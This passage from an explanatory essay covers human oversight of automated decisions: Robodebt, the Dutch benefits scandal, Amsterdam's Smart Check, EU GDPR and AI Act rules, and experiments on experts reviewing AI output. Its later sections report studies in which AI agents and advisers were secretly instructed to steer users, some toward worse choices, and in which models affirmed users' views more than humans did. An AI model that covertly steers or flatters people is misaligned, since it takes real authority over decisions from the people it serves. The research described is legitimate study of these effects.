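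In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the original proposal for cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The NACC said in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that it did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. Anti-corruption investigators can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

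In the Netherlands, politicians accepted responsibility collectively, but the most senior of them faced few consequences. The government resigned two months before an election that was already due. Rutte's party won, and he led the next government too. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office, which paid its fine to another part of the state. Still, the Australian opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) contrasted the resignation with the Australian government's failure to sanction any minister over Robodebt.

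Benefit claimants were blamed first and for longest. They were the humans nearest to the system, in a sense that Elish's theory doesn't emphasise. Dutch officials treated missing receipts as a sign of fraud. When an average produced a debt, Australian officials assumed the recipient had failed to report a change in income and charged a penalty. Claimants had even less control over the system than junior officials did, and much less money to fight it.

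These cases give limited support to the argument for human decision-makers that they can be held accountable. Having someone to blame did not prevent the harm, and no senior official went to prison for it. But investigators could compel people to explain themselves and could check their answers against their emails. The Royal Commission found the evidence behind the second settlement this way, and that settlement was worth more than four times the first. Officials might also be more careful, but only if they expect to be questioned.

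The argument also supports putting a person in charge of the whole system more than it supports having an official sign each decision. A Dutch reviewer who refused to reclaim one family's allowance would have broken the tax office's rules, and the next family's file would have gone through as before. Someone with the power to change the rule or switch off the program could have helped everyone. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including independent audits of automated decisions and a clear way to appeal against them. It also proposes allowing disciplinary findings against the heads of agencies after they leave. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law professor Terry Carney argues that such reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes, which in Robodebt's case included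 intense pressure on officials to find savings.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from the childcare affair when it built Smart Check, software to help decide which applications for social assistance needed investigation. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper that followed the project, reports that the city set out to make the model fair and open to scrutiny. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and left out sensitive details such as nationality.

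Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. Officials could see how much each fact, such as income or an earlier claim, raised or lowered a score, which reviewers in the childcare affair could not.

The model was still biased with nationality left out. Other facts can act as *proxies*, meaning that they are correlated with the missing one, as a postcode may be with ethnicity. An early version of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The developers reweighted the data, making some past cases count for more than others in training, and this reduced the bias in tests on past cases.

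From April to July 2023 the city tried Smart Check on new applications. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, the model labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging too many Dutch nationals and women. The pilot also failed to show that Smart Check was better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

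The reversal may have happened because reweighting corrects the imbalances in one set of past cases, and new applicants may differ from past ones. The developers also had to choose which measure of fairness to aim for, because a model usually cannot satisfy all of them at once, as the dispute over bail scores showed.

Abandoning the model did not make the screening fair, because it left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and they have biases of their own. Smart Check learned from past investigations, so the early version's false alarms about migrants and men may partly reflect whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate and what they had counted as a problem. Caseworkers' bias is harder to measure than a model's. Researchers can test a model on thousands of files, but nobody checks the applications that caseworkers approve without investigating, which is the same selective-labels problem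 that judges' bail decisions raise. To compare caseworkers and the model fairly, a city could investigate a random sample of applications and see which problems each would have missed and whom each would have wrongly suspected.

Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that the digital-rights campaigner Hans de Zwart, who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was shocked to hear that it planned to score every application. Many benefit recipients dislike the idea too. Researchers who surveyed them report in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* that offering a right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. That seems reasonable given Robodebt, where people who appealed could win but the government kept sending the same false debts to everyone else.

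## European law: the duty to keep a person in charge

European Union law deals with automated decisions about people mainly through two regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. Human reviewers did not prevent the Dutch childcare benefits affair, so how well these laws protect people depends largely on what they require of the person in charge.

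### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A bank may therefore be able to let a program refuse the applicant who wants a delivery van, if an officer will look at the case on request.

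The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a bank could have an officer click "confirm" on every refusal and say that a person had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed a related gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

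The German court that heard her case saw that this could leave nobody to explain the refusal. SCHUFA said it had decided nothing, and the lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA would then need to fit one of the three exceptions, and would owe people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

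This test is easier to apply than the *Loomis* rule on risk scores in sentencing, because a regulator can count how often lenders follow a score across many decisions. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, it evidently draws strongly on them, even if an officer signs each letter. If it refuses 60, the answer is much less clear, and the ruling sets no percentage. The ruling is also awkward for credit agencies, because their legal duties depend partly on how other companies use their scores.

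### Reasons other than accuracy

The research on bail showed that human review may not make decisions more accurate, so lawyers also defend Article 22 on other grounds, such as human dignity. According to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the provision protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

This is a serious concern, but it doesn't clearly distinguish machines from people. The Dutch tax officials also treated parents as objects, and a program that approves a loan in ten seconds probably doesn't injure the applicant's dignity. The dignity argument is strongest when a decision rests on a judgment of someone's honesty or character and that person has no way to respond.

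The right to contest a decision addresses that directly. It gives people the voice that matters in research on procedural justice. It is also useful in practice, because the applicant often knows something the file doesn't show, such as that the missed payments were a clerical mistake. To use the right, applicants need to know why they were refused and to reach somebody who can change the decision. SCHUFA's secrecy kept much of the reason from the woman in the German case.

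Article 22 sometimes allows a machine to make the original decision. Under the contract exception, a bank can automate its decisions on all applications and have officers review only the ones that people contest. Officers can then focus on cases where someone suspects a mistake, which seems sensible, but people who are ill, frightened or bad at paperwork may never complain.

Another reason to involve a person is that someone then has to justify the decision. Telling a loan applicant "your score was too low" doesn't justify the refusal. An officer who must explain it to the applicant, and perhaps later to a court, has to find out what lowered the score and decide whether that is a good reason to refuse the loan. The GDPR only partly supports this. Its preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not include that right in its list of minimum safeguards.

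### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act gives more detail on what the human must be able to do. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and assistance to judges. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. It must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The official text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the provider to enable the deployer's overseers to do five things, so far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

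**Understanding and monitoring the system.** Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to detect when it malfunctions. The loan officer, for example, should know that the program predicts badly for the self-employed. Detecting malfunctions is harder, as Schlicker and colleagues found in their experiment with a failing diagnostic AI.

The act stresses the overseer's duty to **remain aware of automation bias** when a system advises a human decision-maker. But awareness may not be enough, as the study of clinicians reading chest X-rays suggested. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also consider the duty hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. If an officer accepts 98 of 100 recommendations, the officer may be careless, or the program may have been right 98 times.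 Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the act should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

A reviewer should be able to **interpret the output correctly**, for example by knowing whether a score of 8 means an 80% chance of default or only a place in the riskiest fifth of applicants. The Dutch officials who received a high risk score with no reasons could not have done this.

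Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system. Article 14 doesn't specify when they should do so. A button that reverses a refusal is also of little use to an officer whose manager questions every reversal. Article 26 of the act therefore requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Overseers must be able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. This duty suits a robot better than a single loan decision, but it could matter a lot for a program that makes thousands of decisions a day. Robodebt's staff saw that the debts were often wrong but had no power to halt them.

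Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten. Both will accept only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if the second checker trusts the first. If both look at the same blurred photograph, the rate will probably be somewhere in between.

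The rule has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the second check is not required if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

An inspector can test a stop button in a few minutes, but testing whether an overseer understands a system or stays alert to its mistakes is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover such requirements. The legal scholar Melanie Fink groups them under the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). The working environment is easy to neglect, but an officer who has to review 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, however good the training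 and software are.

### When the duties begin

None of the duties in Article 14 applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the member states adopted one the following July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 alone and set these dates:

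| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

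The delay happened because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

The rule for older systems may matter more than the delay. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Public authorities have a final deadline, which gives benefit claimants some protection, but no such deadline protects people who apply for jobs or private loans.

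The July regulation weakened two related protections. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission can also limit the oversight duties for some Annex I products if existing safety law protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify the cases in which this applies.

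### Green's case against relying on overseers

The American scholar Ben Green argues that laws of this kind have a more serious flaw than delay. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people to supervise algorithms, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do this. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and when they override it, they often introduce mistakes or biases of their own.

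If Green is right, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule. An agency whose algorithm is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone can point to the official who checks its output, and this may persuade a legislature to allow an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official for not catching the mistake, which puts the official in Elish's moral crumple zone.

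Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it starts using the algorithm. The public could then examine the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Under this rule, Australia's government would have had to defend income averaging in public before sending any debt notices. It would also have struggled to show that Robodebt's staff could correct mistakes, because there were limits on what they could check.

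Walter (2023) similarly recommended, in relation to the draft AI Act, using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory tests of oversight. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore a bad algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. It also gave examples of successful oversight, such as child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice. The radiologists' overrides in the Swedish screening trial are probably another example.

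These successes count against Green's broadest criticism, that people cannot oversee algorithms. They still support his remedy, because oversight that works for mammograms may fail for bail, and an institution can only find out by testing it. Tests cost money and take time, and an agency may be tempted to run them on its best staff in a quiet week. It is more realistic to slip known errors into ordinary work. If a bank plants 20 faulty recommendations among an officer's 1,000 files and the officer catches eight, the bank can estimate that its oversight catches about 40% of such errors.

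### Testing whether overseers prevent discrimination

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested one of the main hopes behind Article 14, that human overseers will protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

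The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants" and measured how they performed on two tasks. In the first, which stood for a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, which stood for a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used the applicants' age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

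Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. The advice showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned the group advised by the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so following it might lead them to discriminate.

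The warning evidently was not enough, because the professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

Automation bias does not explain this well. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those who received its advice earned no more on average than those who had none. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The professionals rejected much of the advice, but did not single out the discriminatory advice. Article 14 mentions the danger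 of relying too much on a system, but these overseers often ignored the system and still failed to protect the applicants.

Their own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. This eases the worry that people would use even a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, but it also means fair advice did not stop them from acting on their own biases.

The experiment was only partly a fair test of oversight. The participants worked in the relevant professions, knew about the bias and could reject any recommendation. But nobody had appointed them to prevent discrimination, and the researchers paid them for picking good performers. The generic models also appeared to be more accurate, at about 91% against 85% for the fair ones, although the researchers had no separate data to confirm this. Participants therefore had some financial reason to accept the discrimination.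 Real employers often create the same conflict, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that a person who can override an unfair system will correct it. It is weaker evidence about trained overseers whose job is to look for discrimination. Participants who gave interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. An employer could provide that guidance and feedback. The Joint Research Centre concluded in its own summary that human oversight alone is not enough (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

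### Distrusting overseers, and connecting them

Johann Laux, who also worked on the study of automation bias in the AI Act, accepts that overseers are unreliable and asks how to design institutions that allow for this. His model in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) is democratic government. Constitutions limit officials' powers and terms of office, make them decide important matters together, and let courts review what they do, rather than relying on them to be wise and honest.

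Laux proposes six principles for treating overseers in the same way: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability in the courts, and transparency. A bank might require an officer to record a reason for accepting a doubtful recommendation as well as for rejecting one, have two officers decide the largest loans, and have an auditor check a sample of these decisions. It might also renew an officer's authority to override only after examining the officer's record. The two-person check for biometric identification already applies the principle of collective decisions.

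This partly answers Green's criticism, because the institution no longer depends on one alert person, though auditors can have the same biases and face the same pressures as the people they audit. But an auditor can look for patterns, as a hospital does when it monitors its screening software. An officer who rejects one woman may have a good reason, but an auditor who compares 5,000 decisions can see whether the bank rejects women more often than men with the same finances. Such monitoring would have exposed the bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which no participant could have seen in 12 choices.

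Isabella Banks (2026) thinks the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks describes oversight as something people do through their relationships with one another, and names three that matter: those among the professionals who use a system, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect.

On this view, professionals keep their expertise partly by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues. Banks worries that AI will displace those conversations, since a risk score looks certain and a chatbot writes convincingly. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. The study gives a plausible reason why professionals might stop asking colleagues for advice, but it doesn't show that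 they have. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis may miss an objection that a colleague would have raised.

Developers need professionals to tell them how the work is really done and where the data are misleading. Professionals can help correct datasets and monitor models, which gives them influence over the system as well as each result. The designers of Robodebt, for example, could have learned about the problem with averaging from one conversation with an Australian compliance officer.

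Banks's account is harder to turn into a legal duty than Laux's, because a regulator can require a second signature but can't make staff talk frankly. Good relationships among staff can also protect a bad practice. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so talking to one another might only have made them more confident. People outside the organisation have less reason to go along with it. If an agency lets its staff see and discuss claimants' complaints together, the staff may notice when 50 people have reported the same mistake.

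## Expert work: analysts and graders who review what an AI proposes

The loan officers, judges and radiologists in the earlier cases review one output at a time, such as a score or a scan. An AI *agent*, a program that carries out a task in many steps, can do a whole analysis and leave an expert to approve it. The analysis requires choices about what to measure and how to compare it. Often more than one choice is reasonable, and the one made depends on the experience and values of whoever makes it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes these choices. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

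### Fifty analysts and a farm programme

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Farms had joined the programme voluntarily, and the cooperative's board wanted to know whether to offer it to every farm or end it. The board would consider it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. Each analyst worked for around an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The analysts all had experience in causal inference (estimating the effect something had) but were new to farming.

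The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis before making a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms inside and outside the programme | Compare how much each group changed over time |
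| Which farms to cover | Farms in the programme | All members of the cooperative |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Offer it to every farm | End it |

An expert could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the answer. Suppose farms in the programme harvest 6% more per hectare but also spend 5% more. The gain in yield per hectare is well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1%, which is below it.

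For each decision, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and put the result in hidden instructions. The agent had to make an honest case for that option and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article from the German technology site KIberblick.

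On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Assuming that nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. The analysts would have chosen the agent's option in all 72 of those and, by chance, in half of the other 28, for a total of 86.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Most decisions involved no disagreement. The agent gave its preference first on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

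The agent's preference had less influence on the final recommendation. It moved the analysts' choices by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). One likely reason is that the analysts already had an estimate of the programme's effect to compare with the board's threshold. But that estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. The coin flips for those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so the 82% is weaker evidence than the 86%.

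### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts mostly recalled their decisions correctly, and 52% felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The rest may still have known that the agent had influenced them. People explaining why they measured yield per hectare normally give an agricultural reason, and may not think it matters who suggested the measure. But a manager reading their explanations could not have told how much the agent had contributed.

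Experts can also be wrong about what influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

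The agent persuaded analysts who heard its case for one option just as well as those who heard its case for the opposite. The analysts arguably still used their own judgement when they accepted a good argument, as a scientist does when adopting a colleague's reasoning. But an expert who would accept whichever case came first has judged that the case is sound without comparing it with the alternative. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

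### How far the result applies

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the participants had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method after seeing which one gives an interesting result. Because the plan was late, the borderline findings should be treated with caution, though it seems unlikely that such a choice could produce an effect of 72 points.

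The hidden instructions are a more serious limitation of the trial, because an ordinary agent might not argue so persistently for one side. But even without the instructions, the agent chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 runs. The trial therefore probably exaggerates how persistently an agent argues, but not its tendency to favor one answer.

The analysts also seem to have gained a lot from using the agent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The people who worked without AI were not a randomised comparison group and may have differed in skill or effort, so it is unclear how much of the gap the agent caused. Still, a cooperative choosing between the two sets of reports would be sensible to take the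 AI-assisted ones.

Using an agent does not always reduce errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work.

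In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Both samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results are compatible, because expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution but may not help them notice that a valid one contains a choice they never considered.

### Formal and real authority

The trial measured whose judgement settled the choice between two defensible options. Since neither option was wrong, the farm analysts' deference was not automation bias, which involves following wrong advice. Researchers usually measure excessive reliance by counting how often people accept wrong answers, and that method requires a right answer to compare with.

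If two methods are equally reasonable, tossing a coin is mostly a fair way to make a technical choice between them in a single report, although the board would probably like to know that its answer depended on a coin toss. It is less fair for a choice about values. Counting every farm equally and counting farms by output reflect different judgments about whose gains matter most, and the members may want to make that judgment themselves.

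The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over it. The organisational economist Nicolai Foss applies this distinction in a November 2026 essay, which *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) summarises and quotes. A manager may have the right to approve an investment, but if the manager always accepts the recommendation of the person who analysed it, that person really decides. An analyst who signs off on ten decisions but forms an independent view on only three has formal authority over all ten and real authority over three.

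According to Foss, overseers must know enough to see what would make a recommendation questionable, consider alternatives to it, and have the time, information and freedom to reject it. The farm analysts knew the methods and could overrule the agent whenever they liked, but they mostly lacked the independent judgement needed to consider alternatives. European law requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and the analysts arguably had enough of each to satisfy such a rule.

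The distinction also explains why several approvals may be weaker evidence than they seem. If three departments recommend the same investment after consulting the same AI system, they may all have started from its assumptions, and the chief executive may in effect be relying on a single analysis. The system's consistency makes this more likely, because three human analysts would probably have chosen at least some methods differently. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own reading of the same image.

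Foss does not think deference is always bad, since an AI may suggest better assumptions than the expert's. He also points out that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. But their makers have incentives, and somebody writes their instructions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, yet more than three-quarters of the people who used them called them helpful. People not only gave up some control over the decision but were also steered toward a worse choice, and finding the adviser helpful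 did not protect them.

### Graders who review a wrong score

The farm analysts knew they were working with AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether that knowledge changes how experts review a recommendation. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, telling some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. Separately, they varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. Because everything else was the same, any difference in how experts reviewed scores under the two labels must come from their beliefs about the source.

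The experiment's outcome measure, the *grading fairness gap*, is a distance calculated from the expert's revised mark. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article about the experiment, reports that this gap was 22% larger under the AI label. Parker takes this to mean that experts corrected a harsh AI more than an equally harsh colleague. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which describes the problem as errors that experts miss. It is safer to conclude only that the label affected the marks, without relying on Parker's account of the direction.

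Anyone trying to improve grading needs to know whether graders correct the AI's suggested scores too little or too much. Suppose an essay deserves 70 and the suggested score is 60. A grader who raises it only to 63 leaves most of the error in place and needs encouragement to intervene more. If the grader raises it to 80 instead, the score is just as wrong, but in the student's favour, and the grader needs the opposite advice.

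Either way, the student's mark would depend on something unrelated to the essay. A school could prevent this by hiding the score's source until the grader has chosen a mark, as Parker suggests. But graders who don't know the source can't calibrate their trust to its reliability. If the software marks essays well but often misreads diagrams, a grader should check the diagrams more carefully, and would need to know that software had marked them.

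### Loss of skill

Experts can correct an AI only as long as they keep their expertise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make this difficult. A company automates an industrial plant partly because human operators make mistakes, but keeps some operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than routine work did. Yet the operators get less practice, because the machine now does that routine work.

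The problem may not appear for years, because operators who once ran the plant by hand can rely on that experience, but the people who replace them never had it. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Foss raises the same problem for junior analysts, who may not learn to compare methods if they routinely accept the ones an agent proposes.

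The best-known evidence that experienced professionals can lose a skill this way is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

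The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall. The two groups of patients may have differed, and the centres performed more examinations in the second period, which may have tired the doctors. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and looked less actively when it was off. That habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but no less dangerous for patients examined without the software.

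Finding a growth is a perceptual task with a right answer, so a decline in that skill is easier to test for than a decline in the ability to make judgement calls. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking changes without their noticing.

The legal scholar Thomas A. Smith makes a theoretical case that experts who accept a machine's advice throughout a career may lose the ability to do without it, even if each decision to accept it was sound. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his essay, which considers a machine whose advice is better than the expert's own judgment. Because accepting such advice is often rational each time, telling people to think for themselves won't help much. Institutions add to the pressure to defer if only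 those who reject a recommendation have to explain themselves.

How much the loss of a skill matters depends on what the skill is for. Few people worry that accountants have become worse at long division. It matters more if analysts lose the ability to compare research methods, because the organisation relies on them to notice when the agent's choice is unsuitable.

### Writing down a view first

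Cornelißen recommends that people note which option they favour before they prompt an agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own. Both proposals would change the usual order, in which the agent gave its view first.

The evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer improves decisions is poor. Even analysts who had already taken a side usually gave it up when the agent disagreed. In the experiment with heart recordings and a failing AI, answering first made no overall difference to accuracy. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, adds that in the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first may also help little if the expert has not yet thought about the question, as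 was probably true of many analysts new to farming.

A written first view also lets an organisation measure how much influence the agent has, regardless of accuracy. If analysts change their first choice in 60% of disagreements with the agent, nearly always towards the agent's choice, their manager can see who has real authority and decide whether that is acceptable. The final report would not show this. Requiring experts to give reasons for accepting a recommendation wouldn't show it either, because the agent supplies reasons with its recommendation, and most of the farm analysts repeated them.

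Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users now bear almost all the burden of such checks but lack the means to carry them out. They want developers to build support for critical judgement into agents, and employers to adopt working practices that keep people's skills from fading. This seems fairer than expecting each analyst to resist an AI's influence alone, and probably more effective. In experiments that Requarth describes, warning people about biased writing suggestions did not stop the suggestions from changing their attitudes.

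### Arguing both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues also suggest that an agent should give the best argument for each option. This more directly addresses the problem in their trial, where the analysts heard a good case for one option and little about the other. It would give junior analysts some practice comparing methods, too.

The trial didn't test having the agent argue for both options, and this may work less well than it sounds. An agent that usually prefers one option could make a weaker case for the other without anyone noticing. The order of the arguments might also affect the analyst's choice. A busy analyst could skip both arguments and ask which option the agent recommends, which would effectively return the decision to the agent.

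For the farm programme, an agent could also run the analysis with every combination of choices. Four decisions with two options each make 16 combinations, which would be tedious for a person to run but quick for an agent that writes its own code. If the programme clears the board's threshold in all 16, the choices hardly matter, and the analyst can accept the agent's preferences. If it clears the threshold only when yield is measured per hectare, the analyst knows that this decision needs careful thought, and can ask the board whether it cares more about using land well or about saving money.

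## Across the cases: whom people prefer and when a combination does better

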